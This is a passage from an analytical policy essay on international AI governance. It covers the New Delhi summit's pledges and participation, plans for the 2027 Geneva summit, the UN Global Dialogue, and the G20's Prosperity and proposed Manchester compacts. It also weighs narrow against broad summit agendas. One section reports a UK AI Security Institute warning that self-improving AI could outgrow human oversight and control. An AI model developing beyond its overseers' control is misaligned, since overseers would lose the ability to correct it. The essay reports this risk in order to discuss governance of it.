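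The deadline for the first pledge has not passed, so it is too early to say whether companies have kept it. They are expected to report progress through existing channels such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process, which is also voluntary. In an early sign of activity on the second pledge, Anthropic announced during the summit that it would work with Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI on tests relevant to India.

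Neither pledge covers dangerous abilities or adds to the thresholds that companies promised in Seoul. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects "didn't make it to the official outcome". He is right about the declaration and the pledges, but he overlooked *AI and Child Safety*, a separate document that appears in IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the government's list of summit results. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called it "a good sign" that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements.

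### Attendance and influence

The summit was by far the largest in the series. In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Alanoca and Okolo put the number of recorded participants at 600,000, compared with just over 1,000 in Paris. The Asia Group says more than 500,000 people attended over five days. Either figure may count people more than once if they attended on several days. The summit was also the first in the series open to people without an invitation.

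The organisers also collected 250,946 pledges from students in 24 hours. The pledges were impressive as publicity, but they did not record what students thought governments should do. An exhibition can also inform visitors about AI without anyone asking for their views. The declaration's wording was settled before any visitors arrived, so they could not have changed it during the week.

Organisations had earlier chances to contribute. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, took part in three consultations on skills, energy efficiency and access to AI resources, which the working group chairs held before the summit. The OECD invited developers anywhere to submit testing software, but it did not ask for their opinions.

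The best evidence that outsiders had some influence comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Summary of AI Impact Summit Activities*. The initiative, whose members include companies as well as civil society groups, worked with the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi. The two organisations spent almost a year talking to the Indian government, joined two of the summit's expert groups, and say they helped to shape the pledge on multilingual testing.

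This is the two organisations' own account, and the centre's director, Jhalak Kakkar, is also one of the writers who praised the pledge with Bhatia. Even so, it is stronger evidence than anyone has produced for the consultation before Paris, because the two organisations took part in the official process and their subject appears in the result.

They also paid for about 50 experts, mostly from developing countries, to travel to Delhi, and held two events there. The first, on 16 February, drew close to 300 people from universities and civil society. The second, an official satellite event, drew more than 400 people from over 55 countries. Around 40% came from civil society, 13% from governments and 10% from companies.

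This was a serious effort to widen the debate, but it took place alongside the main summit. The Global Network Initiative, which had good relations with the hosts and little reason to exaggerate, writes that the first event made room for "critical conversations that were largely absent from the main Summit proceedings".

Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, welcomed the open admission but pointed out that civil society groups were excluded from the main discussions on the fourth day, when the heads of the big technology companies attended. She made the point on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. The dates also overlapped with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

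### How the Internet Freedom Foundation mapped the programme

The most detailed study of who controlled the agenda is *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (2026) by Apar Gupta, founding director of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group. Gupta examined who was organising the summit's 793 public events. Central and state government bodies were involved in about 40% of them, and multinational companies and industry associations in another 35%.

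That leaves about a quarter of the programme, or roughly 200 events, for everyone else. This is still a lot, and probably gave civil society more sessions than Bletchley did. Gupta's stronger point is that company heads had a "CEO Roundtable" and a place at the "Leaders' Plenary", while union leaders, human rights defenders and marginalised communities had no forum of similar standing. Running one of the 200 sessions did not give campaigners the access to heads of government that chief executives had.

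Gupta also did a "rough keyword analysis" of the programme. He found that words such as "innovation", "growth" and "scale" appeared throughout, while "human rights", "surveillance", "bias" and "caste" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level sessions. He gives no word counts, so readers can't tell how large the difference was. Titles may also not reflect everything a session covered, since one called "AI for inclusive growth" might have discussed discrimination at length.

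He wrote before the summit opened, so his study covers what the organisers planned rather than what speakers said. He is also a strong critic of the Modi government's record on digital rights. But the figures on organisers do not depend on his politics, and the declaration's vocabulary later showed the same pattern.

Several later critics relied on this mapping. Sinha cited it, Alanoca and Okolo cited Sinha, and CPPR repeated Gupta's point about the missing forum for civil society, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The accounts from Nelson, Derechos Digitales and the Global Network Initiative are stronger evidence because they come from people who attended.

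### Amnesty's criticism

Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* (2026) goes further than the complaints about access. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said AI summits had proved "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protection for rights. She accused governments and companies of deepening their alliances through weak voluntary agreements, and said the hosts had "papered over" the use of facial recognition and automated welfare systems in India.

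Amnesty wants governments to ban technologies that are incompatible with human rights and to create "meaningful mechanisms for public participation". It does not describe those mechanisms.

The declaration supports much of this criticism. Governments made no binding commitments and did not mention rights. Amnesty has also researched harm from public-sector AI in India, including the Telangana case and a 2021 investigation of facial recognition in Hyderabad. But Guevara Rosas overstated her case when she said strong engagement with civil society on rights was "woefully absent from the start", because the preparations included consultations and expert groups, although these had little visible effect on the declaration.

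JURIST's legal news article *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* reports that a coalition of digital rights groups said the summit had not meaningfully taken up recommendations from grassroots organisations, including duties on transparency and independent oversight. The declaration does not include either of these duties.

Stronger wording in the New Delhi Declaration might not have changed much. Gupta recalls that when India chaired the G20, members adopted a framework for digital public infrastructure, such as identity and payment systems, that included commitments on human rights and transparency. In the same period, India passed a data protection law that lets the government exempt public bodies. Transparency campaigners say the law has also weakened the right to information. A government that ignored the G20 commitments could also have ignored a sentence on human rights in the declaration,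 although critics could have cited that sentence.

### How India and researchers in developing countries defended the summit

Indian officials presented the lack of obligations as an advantage. According to NDTV's *88 Nations Adopt New Delhi Declaration, Back India's "AI For All" Vision*, they said the voluntary frameworks were meant to encourage cooperation rather than impose regulation, and would attract more countries, especially developing ones.

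The list of signatories supports the last part, since it includes Bhutan, Fiji, Gambia, Guyana and Suriname, none of which was at Bletchley. CPPR also sees an advantage in letting countries pick the projects that suit their needs and capacity. A small ministry with no use for a discussion of frontier thresholds may still benefit from a free benchmark or a training guide.

CPPR is less convinced that this is enough. It argues that India's credibility will depend on how it deals with harmful uses of AI at home, and criticises the failure to address the power of a few large companies. Mozilla was one of the few organisations to hold a panel on competition.

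*The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda*, from the African policy research institute Research ICT Africa, is similarly mixed. It welcomes the broader range of countries, the attention to AI as a route to development as well as a source of danger, and an agenda that was "certainly more public-interest facing" than earlier ones. But it finds the commitments minimal and the practical detail thin, and points out that governments had not explained how they would pay for the infrastructure that wider access requires.

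Derechos Digitales also welcomed the respect for national sovereignty, which leaves each country room to make its own rules, and the acknowledgement of existing international processes, in a text that both China and the US were willing to sign. It valued the chance for groups from developing countries to meet and plan together.

Research ICT Africa criticised earlier safety debates for often concentrating on frontier risks and ignoring dangers already present in Africa, such as AI-enabled hate campaigns, discrimination and damage to elections. In New Delhi, governments dropped frontier risks from their declaration but did not add any of these dangers.

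## Geneva 2027, the UN dialogue and the G20: what is being prepared

Governments will discuss AI at three large meetings in 2027. The UN holds its second Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May, Switzerland hosts the fifth AI summit in Geneva in June, and Britain hosts the leaders of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the US, China and the EU, in November. As of early December 2026, the organisers have settled the dates and broad aims, but most of what governments might agree on is still just proposed or hoped for.

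| Process | Decided | Proposed | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva AI Summit | Dates, theme, two priorities, a rule on sponsors | Practical tools, a register of commitments, citizens' assemblies | Partnerships that outlast the summit |
| UN Global Dialogue | A second meeting in May 2027 | Bans on some uses of AI, more help for civil society to attend | A "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process |
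| G20 | A short text on training and hiring, with no list of signatories | The Manchester Compact on AI safety | Agreement by November 2027 |

### What Switzerland has decided

The Swiss government set the summit's direction on 12 August 2026. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI. The government put Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge of coordination, and estimated that the main event would cost about 6 million Swiss francs.

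The word "safe" is a small change from the New Delhi declaration, which did not use it. But neither priority names a particular harm, and the announcement does not mention safety testing. *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a page from the federal communications office (BAKOM), describes the priorities as open enough to allow for new developments.

Swiss officials had been more specific in an internal paper of June 2025, later released in UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). The two ministries, which cover communications and foreign affairs, warned that AI could damage human rights through discriminatory results, opaque decisions and misuse of sensitive data, and that unequal access to computing power and data could deepen existing inequalities. They also wanted the summit to promote Switzerland as a good place for AI business. The organisers know about these everyday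 harms but have so far not committed the summit to doing anything about them.

The organisers have not promised a declaration. The government hopes for "partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" with a lasting effect. An earlier brochure for sponsors was more definite. It said that work with working groups would start in September 2026 and that the groups would make concrete progress before the summit, for example through declarations or agreements. If the organisers keep to that plan, officials will settle much of the wording before June, as they did for earlier summits.

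### Sponsors and the guest list

According to the August announcement, sponsors may not influence the summit's "strategic direction, official agenda or political outcomes". The rule matters because Switzerland needs their money. The budget drawn up in December 2025 was about 5 million francs, and the ministries had a gap of 2 million to fill. By then, cantons, companies, foundations, universities and civil society institutions had promised 2.5 million.

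The rule leaves room for the benefits in the ministries' sponsorship offer. A "gold" partner, paying at least 250,000 francs, would get a place on a panel in the official programme, six entries to the core summit and two seats at a VIP dinner. A partner paying 5,000 francs would get one entry. The core summit is by invitation only, so people cannot simply buy a ticket.

That offer is older than the rule, and the government may have changed the offer since. But a company could buy a speaking slot without breaking the rule as written. Panellists can put a case to the ministers and officials in the room, though they cannot rewrite a declaration. A trade union without 250,000 francs would need an invitation to speak. The organisers could reduce the problem by publishing which speakers come from sponsors.

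### Who can take part in the preparations

The main preparatory programme is the "Road to Geneva", a series of events and consultations in the months before the summit. BAKOM describes them as open to "governments, businesses, researchers and civil society". As in the Seoul Declaration, the list does not include the general public.

Individuals have one way to contribute, through the Plateforme Tripartite, a public forum run by BAKOM and open to anyone interested. Its members could suggest subjects for the summit until the end of November 2025, and together with federal offices they submitted more than 80 responses. A nurse or a call-centre worker could have contributed, but only if they knew the forum existed. The ministries' draft budget included 14,000 francs for involving Swiss stakeholders, mainly through this forum, and 155,000 francs for an evening reception for ordinary visitors.

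GenAI Zürich, an AI conference, and ICT4Peace, a foundation, published the first consultation report, *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026), in April. It draws on an invitation-only roundtable with 42 participants, which two Swiss ambassadors helped moderate, and 55 written submissions collected online. The roundtable list includes Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Swisscom and several people from the university ETH Zurich, but no trade union. Most of the written submissions came from people in technology, business and research, although a student and a recent graduate also replied. The organisers acknowledge that this is not a representative survey.

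Participants were frustrated with summits that produce principles and nothing else. The report makes 15 recommendations, including these:

- limit the agenda to five subjects: trusted infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian law, and help for smaller states
- produce things people can use afterwards, such as audit formats, incident-report forms and checklists for public bodies and small firms
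- consider a separate strand of work on human control and high-risk uses of AI, especially in war and surveillance
- deal with changes to work across several strands
- involve developing countries in designing the work from the start
- set up a way to track results before the summit takes place

An audit format is more practical than most sentences in the New Delhi Declaration, because an official buying welfare software could use it the next day. But the recommendations reflect who was consulted. Two are about certified computing power and attracting investment to AI, and none is about bias in hiring or the right to appeal an automated decision.

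Some participants proposed citizens' assemblies, public consultation and work with schools, and the report's summary of both discussions says citizens should have "meaningful roles, not just symbolic presence". But none of the 15 recommendations asks for an assembly or any other way to consult the public. This is a little odd, since participants repeatedly named direct democracy as one of Switzerland's strengths.

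A second consultation, held online on 6 May, reached further abroad. BAKOM co-hosted it with the Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, which had both worked on the Indian summit's multilingual pledge. More than 65 people from five regions joined, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). They wanted the summit to prioritise existing harms, such as biometric surveillance, the use of communities' data without consent, and data centres' consumption of energy and water. They also asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a timetable for each. Every promise in such a register would be at step 4 of the four-step scale.

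Their most consistent request was for money to attend. Groups that study the effects of AI in poorer countries often cannot afford to travel to Geneva, and some of their members are refused visas. In their December draft, the ministries set aside 30,000 francs for the expenses of important outside participants such as speakers. The budget has grown since, so the organisers may have set aside more.

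Participants also asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and for an explanation of how their suggestions affect decisions. The August announcement promises neither. According to a Global Network Initiative workshop report, Remy Friedman of the Swiss foreign ministry said the organisers intend to connect existing communities rather than create new ones. That saves time and draws on people who know the subject, but mainly reaches people who already belong to an organisation. Switzerland still has time to convene a citizens' panel before June but has not announced one.

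### What the UN Dialogue and the Scientific Panel are for

Unlike the summits, where the host chooses the guests, the UN Dialogue is open to every member state. Governments committed to it in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital policy, and the General Assembly then established it by resolution, as Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* explains. It is meant for governments and others to discuss international cooperation and share good practice, not to negotiate a treaty.

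The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI supplies evidence for these discussions in an annual report. It is separate from the group behind the International AI Safety Report, which governments backed at Bletchley. In Paris, signatories reaffirmed their commitment to starting both the panel and the Dialogue.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations from outside government, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

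Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* notes that organisations needed accreditation and that people acting "solely in a personal capacity" could not attend. A union official could therefore represent warehouse workers, who could not attend on their own behalf. Anyone could watch on UN Web TV, but the UN did not consult the public.

Governments also had more time to speak. The timetable in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gave them two hours in the main hall on the first morning, followed by one hour for a session with other stakeholders. Outside organisations could also apply to lead thematic discussions, as the co-chairs had invited both them and governments to do, according to Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue*.

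### What the first Dialogue produced on societal risks

The main result is a summary by the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. Like the chair's summary from Bletchley, it is not a text that governments signed. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN office for digital technologies, lists four areas where the co-chairs saw views coming together:

- AI has great promise but also wide social, economic, ethical and cultural implications.
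- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Human rights, and in particular the protection of children, must be considered at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The third area goes beyond the New Delhi Declaration, which does not mention human rights. But "must be considered" is a weak requirement, and the co-chairs do not specify who should meet it. None of the four areas covers job losses or safety testing directly.

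The Scientific Panel was more pointed about two societal risks, warning that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality and questioning whether existing liability rules can hold multinational companies responsible for harm from their products. Both warnings appear in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), which five coalitions of campaign groups wrote together. The liability problem arises, for example, when a welfare agency relies on software built on a foreign company's model and wrongly cuts off a claimant's benefits. The fault may lie in the model, the software or the agency's settings, and the claimant has little chance of finding out which.

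IISD reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities in a speech to the Dialogue. Red lines here are uses of AI that governments should forbid. The five coalitions wanted the co-chairs to list examples of red lines, including mass biometric surveillance, social scoring and weapons that choose targets without meaningful human control. They also asked for a right to a remedy, with deadlines, for people harmed by automated decisions. The co-chairs' list of common ground included human rights but not bans or remedies.

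The coalitions welcomed the Dialogue as a start and praised the co-chairs, which makes their complaints about participation more credible. They said that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that direct contact between governments and everyone else was "limited". They asked for help with visas, better representation of civil society among plenary speakers, and at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels. They also proposed stronger links with the AI summits, which would be feasible because the New York meeting comes about a month before Geneva.

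### The call for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process

At the Dialogue's opening, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that Switzerland chairs this year. The coalition has 41 members, according to Media Rights Agenda's *Freedom Online Coalition Welcomes UN Global Dialogue on AI*. Rösti called for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, as translated in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026), and said the UN should set an example in its own practices. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats. CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue* reports that a joint statement from the coalition adds censorship and discrimination.

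These words on societal harm are clearer than anything in the New Delhi Declaration, but they are a request from about a fifth of the UN's members. The other members would have to accept any change to the rules of the Dialogue. Rösti's ministry is also leading preparations for the Geneva summit, so Switzerland can apply the same standard there without anyone's permission, though the core summit is still by invitation only.

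Even if the coalition achieved all its aims, people who belong to no organisation would still be unable to register for the Dialogue, and no panel of citizens would report to it.

### The AI Prosperity Compact

Only one of the G20's two compacts has been written. That one, the US Commerce Department's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), dates from 2 September 2026 in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the US presidency of the group. It is three paragraphs long and almost entirely about work.

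Signatories pledge to put workers "at the heart of this AI-driven transformation". They "will, on a voluntary basis, invest" in training and education, and they "seek to expand hiring opportunities". The training promise reaches step 3 because it names an action, though without an amount or a date, while the hiring promise is an intention. Ministers in Seoul only welcomed efforts to explore retraining, so the compact is firmer on this one subject than any of the summit declarations.

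It is unclear who made the promise, because the published text has a blank for the signatory's name and no list of signatories. A pledge to expand hiring suits an employer better than a government, so the text may be a form for companies to complete. In that case, each company would need only its own management's approval, and the pledge would not bind G20 governments, even politically.

The compact treats the effect of AI on work as a demand for new skills. It says AI "may contribute to evolving labor demands", but does not mention redundancy, pay or working conditions. Under the compact, a bookkeeper who loses her job might get a training course if her employer has signed it and chooses to pay. The compact would give her no say in how the employer introduces the software, because it does not mention unions or consultation. It does not mention human rights either.

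### The AI Security Institute's warning

Britain's proposal is about a different danger, that AI could improve itself without human involvement. AI companies increasingly use AI to build their next models. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee about a letter in which the AI Security Institute wrote that the prospect of such self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to the Reuters report *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026).

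The institute believes that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it is "highly uncertain". It also wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will work on much more capable systems.

The second point is the stronger basis for policy because it does not depend on a forecast. Even if self-improving AI is years away, governments have good reason to want better evidence before companies build systems that existing techniques may not control. The institute has a stake in the remedy because it does independent testing itself, but it also has better access to unreleased models than most outsiders and stated its uncertainty openly.

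### The proposed Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four guardrails. People should be able to control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of "bad actors".

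No text of the compact exists yet. Britain has made the firmest commitment so far. Its AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards, for discussion, before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This commitment reaches step 4 because it has a responsible body and a deadline. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies.

| Subject | AI Prosperity Compact | Manchester Compact, as proposed |
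|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Voluntary spending on training, and an aim to hire more | Not in the guardrails |
| Rights | No mention | No mention |
| Safety testing | No mention | Independent experts check how developers manage risks |
| The public | No role | Told about risks, and meant to feel confident |
| Who would have to agree | Whoever fills in the blank | G20 governments, with cooperation from AI companies |

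The proposal is closer to Bletchley's agenda than to anything governments agreed in Paris or New Delhi, but its guardrails could still help with some societal harms. A duty to report incidents would help a rejected job applicant if "incidents" included a recruitment tool that marked down women. Britain has not defined the word, and since 2025 it has told its institute not to focus on bias, so a narrower meaning seems more likely.

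The public has a slightly larger role here than in the American text, because developers would have to be open with people as well as with governments. Burnham said AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is a fair answer to anyone who thinks companies should decide. But governments would decide how much risk everyone should accept, and he did not propose consulting the public about it.

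### Who would have to agree

G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus, so one determined government could block the compact or weaken it. The US matters most because it is home to most of the leading developers. In New Delhi, its officials rejected centralised oversight of AI, and its own framework for testing models before release is voluntary and secret. An American government might accept the principle of human control fairly easily but object to the guardrails on disclosure and independent checks, which would require companies to change what they do.

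China's agreement would also matter, because Chinese companies build advanced models. A compact without either country would leave out many of the most capable models.

Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November and planned to speak to the head of OpenAI. The companies' agreement could bring some openness sooner than a G20 text would. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to act.

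## Should AI summits cover societal harms, and who should take part?

Burnham's proposed compact would return governments' attention to the most advanced AI, after two summits that focused mostly on other topics. People who work on AI governance disagree about that focus. Some want summits to concentrate on severe risks, others on harms that AI already causes, and others on unequal access to the technology. The US administration rejects global governance of AI altogether.

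### The case for a narrow agenda

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy memo, gives the fullest defence of a narrow agenda. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, several Chinese academics, two Google DeepMind employees, and Henry de Zoete, who led the UK's work on the Bletchley summit.

They argue that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN all deal with AI, but none concentrates on the most capable systems. They also argue that a clear scope makes agreement easier, citing the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They fear that a summit on everything would get caught up in wider disputes, such as how to regulate social media. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, likewise wanted summits to keep to "mitigating catastrophic risks from advanced AI". *Domestic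 frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), an academic paper, calls the summit series a "natural venue" for agreeing risk thresholds and notes that China has taken part productively.

Velasco and colleagues would split the summits into two tracks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, with the leading companies as observers. Their list of possible members has the EU and 15 countries, none of them in Africa or Latin America. A larger group would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and how it affects society. Governments would put most of their political effort into the core group's declarations.

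The memo acknowledges that this may create "artificial divisions", since the same model can help a criminal write malware and an employer sort job applications. But it argues that the most capable systems pose special problems and still need a dedicated track.

Other forums have a mixed recent record on the societal harms that summits leave to them. In June 2026, G7 leaders adopted a declaration on protecting children online, with commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated abuse material, according to Brookings. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, which include recruitment software, by 16 months. A summit that leaves a subject to another forum has nothing to offer the people affected if that forum is late or fails.

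Supporters of a narrow agenda can fairly reply that a summit might do no better with a wider one, since governments in Paris and New Delhi took up wider subjects and promised little on them. But a narrow subject did not produce agreement on thresholds after Seoul either. The comparison with ozone is also too favorable to a narrow agenda. The Montreal Protocol is a binding treaty on listed chemicals, whereas the memo defines advanced AI as systems that match or exceed today's most powerful ones, so the systems covered change with every major release.

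### Putting present harms first

After Bletchley, an academic quoted in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* said that frontier AI "should not be used as an excuse" to leave "well-established harms" unregulated. Rights groups, unions and the AI Now Institute hold similar views. They have better evidence, because researchers can study people whom an algorithm has already turned down for a job or a benefit.

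Like the signatories of the 2023 open letter, they also argue that present and future harms cannot be separated. To investigate a biased recruitment tool, a regulator needs access to the model, independent testers and a way to make the supplier answer questions. It would need the same things to investigate a model that might help someone build a weapon. A government that has never managed the first kind of investigation will probably struggle with the second, which is harder.

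Few people in this camp dismiss severe risks. In a report on the first UN Dialogue, published by the Global Network Initiative, five civil society coalitions proposed red lines, including one against AI that meaningfully adds to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. They also asked governments to define safety more broadly. They wanted social audits, assessments of the effects on women, and minimum performance standards for different groups of people wherever courts, clinics or welfare offices use AI.

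One objection is that strong evidence is a poor test of what deserves attention. The UN's scientific panel warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act on it. Governments that always start with the best-documented harms will respond late to new ones. Good evidence can even be a reason to leave a harm off a summit's agenda, because a country that already knows hiring software discriminates can pass a law without waiting for 90 other governments.

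National law has limits, however. Suppose a Kenyan regulator finds that a recruitment tool built on an American model marks women down. The regulator can order the employer to stop using the tool, but it may need the model developer's test results to find the cause, and it has little power to demand them. Governments at a summit could ask companies to supply such results to any regulator with a good reason to see them.

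So whether a harm belongs at a summit depends less on how severe or well documented it is than on whether countries need each other's help to deal with it. Only some societal harms meet that test. A country can retrain its own bookkeepers, but it would find it much harder to deal alone with election fakes made abroad, or with a market that a few foreign companies dominate.

### Access as the first problem

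India and many other developing countries start from unequal access. A speaker at a UN meeting said, according to the transcript, that 118 countries, mostly in the developing world, are not meaningfully engaged in the main international discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024, and 5G networks reach 12% of its people, compared with 70% in Asia and the Pacific.

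These figures support the argument that access has to come before safety, because a country without computing power, trained officials or a place in the discussions can't test or regulate AI. This is a stronger argument for access than the usual one about sharing benefits.

The best objection is in the AI Now Institute's essay on the New Delhi summit, published with two partner organisations. In it, Deshmukh and colleagues worry that governments will settle for "more compute, and everyone gets an LLM" (a large language model) and leave the big companies' power intact. They point to India's open digital payments system. Its promoters presented such public systems as an alternative to the technology giants, but Google Pay and Walmart-owned PhonePe now dominate it. Work on local languages could likewise bring the largest American models more customers without supporting any local alternative.

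The UN's panel said the divide comes from unequal capacity to influence how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. The five coalitions added that the 2.2 billion people who are offline are also largely missing from AI training data. Connecting them to the internet would not by itself correct that gap in the data.

Supporters of wider access can reasonably reply that a clinic using a foreign model today may be better off than one that waits years for a domestic model. Access programmes can also give countries equipment of their own. Before the Paris summit, its organiser Anne Bouverot backed a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to pay for computing infrastructure in developing countries, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts.

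The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before its Dialogue. According to Brookings, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and most other groups ranked safety first. This shows that governments' priorities can differ from those of others who take an interest. It does not establish that governments want access while their citizens want protection, because the submissions came from people and organisations that chose to write, and many of the non-governmental ones may well have come from richer countries.

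### The American case for national policy

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave the clearest statement of the American position in New Delhi. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he said (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He said governance "must be local" because it should serve the needs of particular people, and that international efforts are often either "purely symbolic" or a sacrifice of national self-determination. He also argued that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.

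This is partly an argument about accountability, because voters can remove a government that regulates AI badly but not an international body. Small firms may also struggle to afford to comply with rules that governments wrote with the largest developers in mind. But Kratsios also said the administration wanted a national framework to protect children, workers, families and communities, and that such safeguards were necessary to earn the public's trust.

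He said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three-quarters of them outside the United States. This complicates his own position, because those people have no vote on American policy and most of their governments have little influence over how American companies build their models.

Kratsios would presumably answer that each country can set its own conditions for using AI. The EU can do so because its market is large, but a small country has much less leverage. Kratsios also offered to help partners buy and run infrastructure under their own control, though this was partly a sales pitch for American exports.

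In practice the administration is less hostile to international talks than he sounded. The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration at the same summit, a contrast that Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* points out. In June it signed a statement on AI and economic opportunity with 34 other countries. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held a first AI dialogue in September, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. In Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

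The United States therefore objects mainly to international rules and central institutions. A host that wants the United States to sign can probably include societal subjects, but will find it much harder to include duties for companies.

A host could also try to satisfy everyone else at once. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes something like this for the UN, with a framework for testing frontier models, a declaration on information integrity, a plan for access, and guidelines for AI in public services. Under this proposal, the work would take several years, and a two-day summit could not do all of it well.

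### What affected people can add

The argument from legitimacy is that people who have to live with a decision should have some say in it. Tim Davies of Connected by Data, which organised the People's Panel, applied this to the UN in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), urging it to draw on "the appetite of publics across the world" to be included in the debate. Even the advocates of a small core group accept part of this. Velasco and colleagues write that a summit needs to be recognised as fair and representative, and should seek out views from developing countries.

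One argument for including affected people is that they notice harms that testers miss. For example, Singapore's exercise on cultural bias relied on local experts. A welfare claimant who has spent weeks trying to correct their record may also know about a fault that never appears in the software's test results.

These two arguments lead to inviting different people. To learn about faults in welfare software, a host needs a few claimants and caseworkers who know the software well, and they need not be typical of the population. To learn how much risk the public will accept for cheaper services, the host needs a group that resembles the public. An expert from a digital rights charity may be excellent for the first purpose but unsuitable for the second.

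### Speed, secrecy and elected governments

After the Paris summit, De Zoete called for a summit every six months in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*. "We can't wait 12 months," he wrote, because companies had gone from releasing new models yearly to quarterly.

Public consultation may take less time than people assume. The People's Panel sat for a week, and Make.org's consultation before the Paris summit was open for about seven weeks. Even with recruitment and preparation, either could fit between summits six months apart. Officials' attention may be a bigger constraint than time. In an update to the Oxford memo, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) warn against letting public engagement grow at the expense of sustained work on frontier AI.

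The original memo argues that a summit open to every country would be more complex and less likely to reach agreement. This is probably true of adding negotiators, because each one can hold up a text. A citizens' panel adds much less difficulty because it gives advice and has no veto.

Some subjects should stay confidential. A public panel should not see the exact questions that got a model to explain how to make a pathogen. Diplomats may also find it easier to compromise in private. But a panel doesn't need secret information to discuss which harms matter most, or whether people wrongly refused a benefit should have a right of appeal. A declaration also doesn't have to stay secret until leaders sign it. The Paris draft leaked, and governments still signed almost the same text.

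The most serious objection is that elected governments already represent their citizens and answer to the whole electorate, unlike campaign groups, which answer to their members and funders. Kratsios's demand for local governance and Burnham's view that elected governments should shape AI's future both depend on this idea.

Ministers' accountability to voters is a good reason to leave the decision with them, but a weaker reason not to consult anyone else. People vote on taxes, hospitals and many other issues at once, and hardly anyone bases their vote on a summit declaration. Some signatories don't hold free elections. Advice from a panel would give ministers more to consider while leaving the decision to them.

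### When organised groups speak for the public

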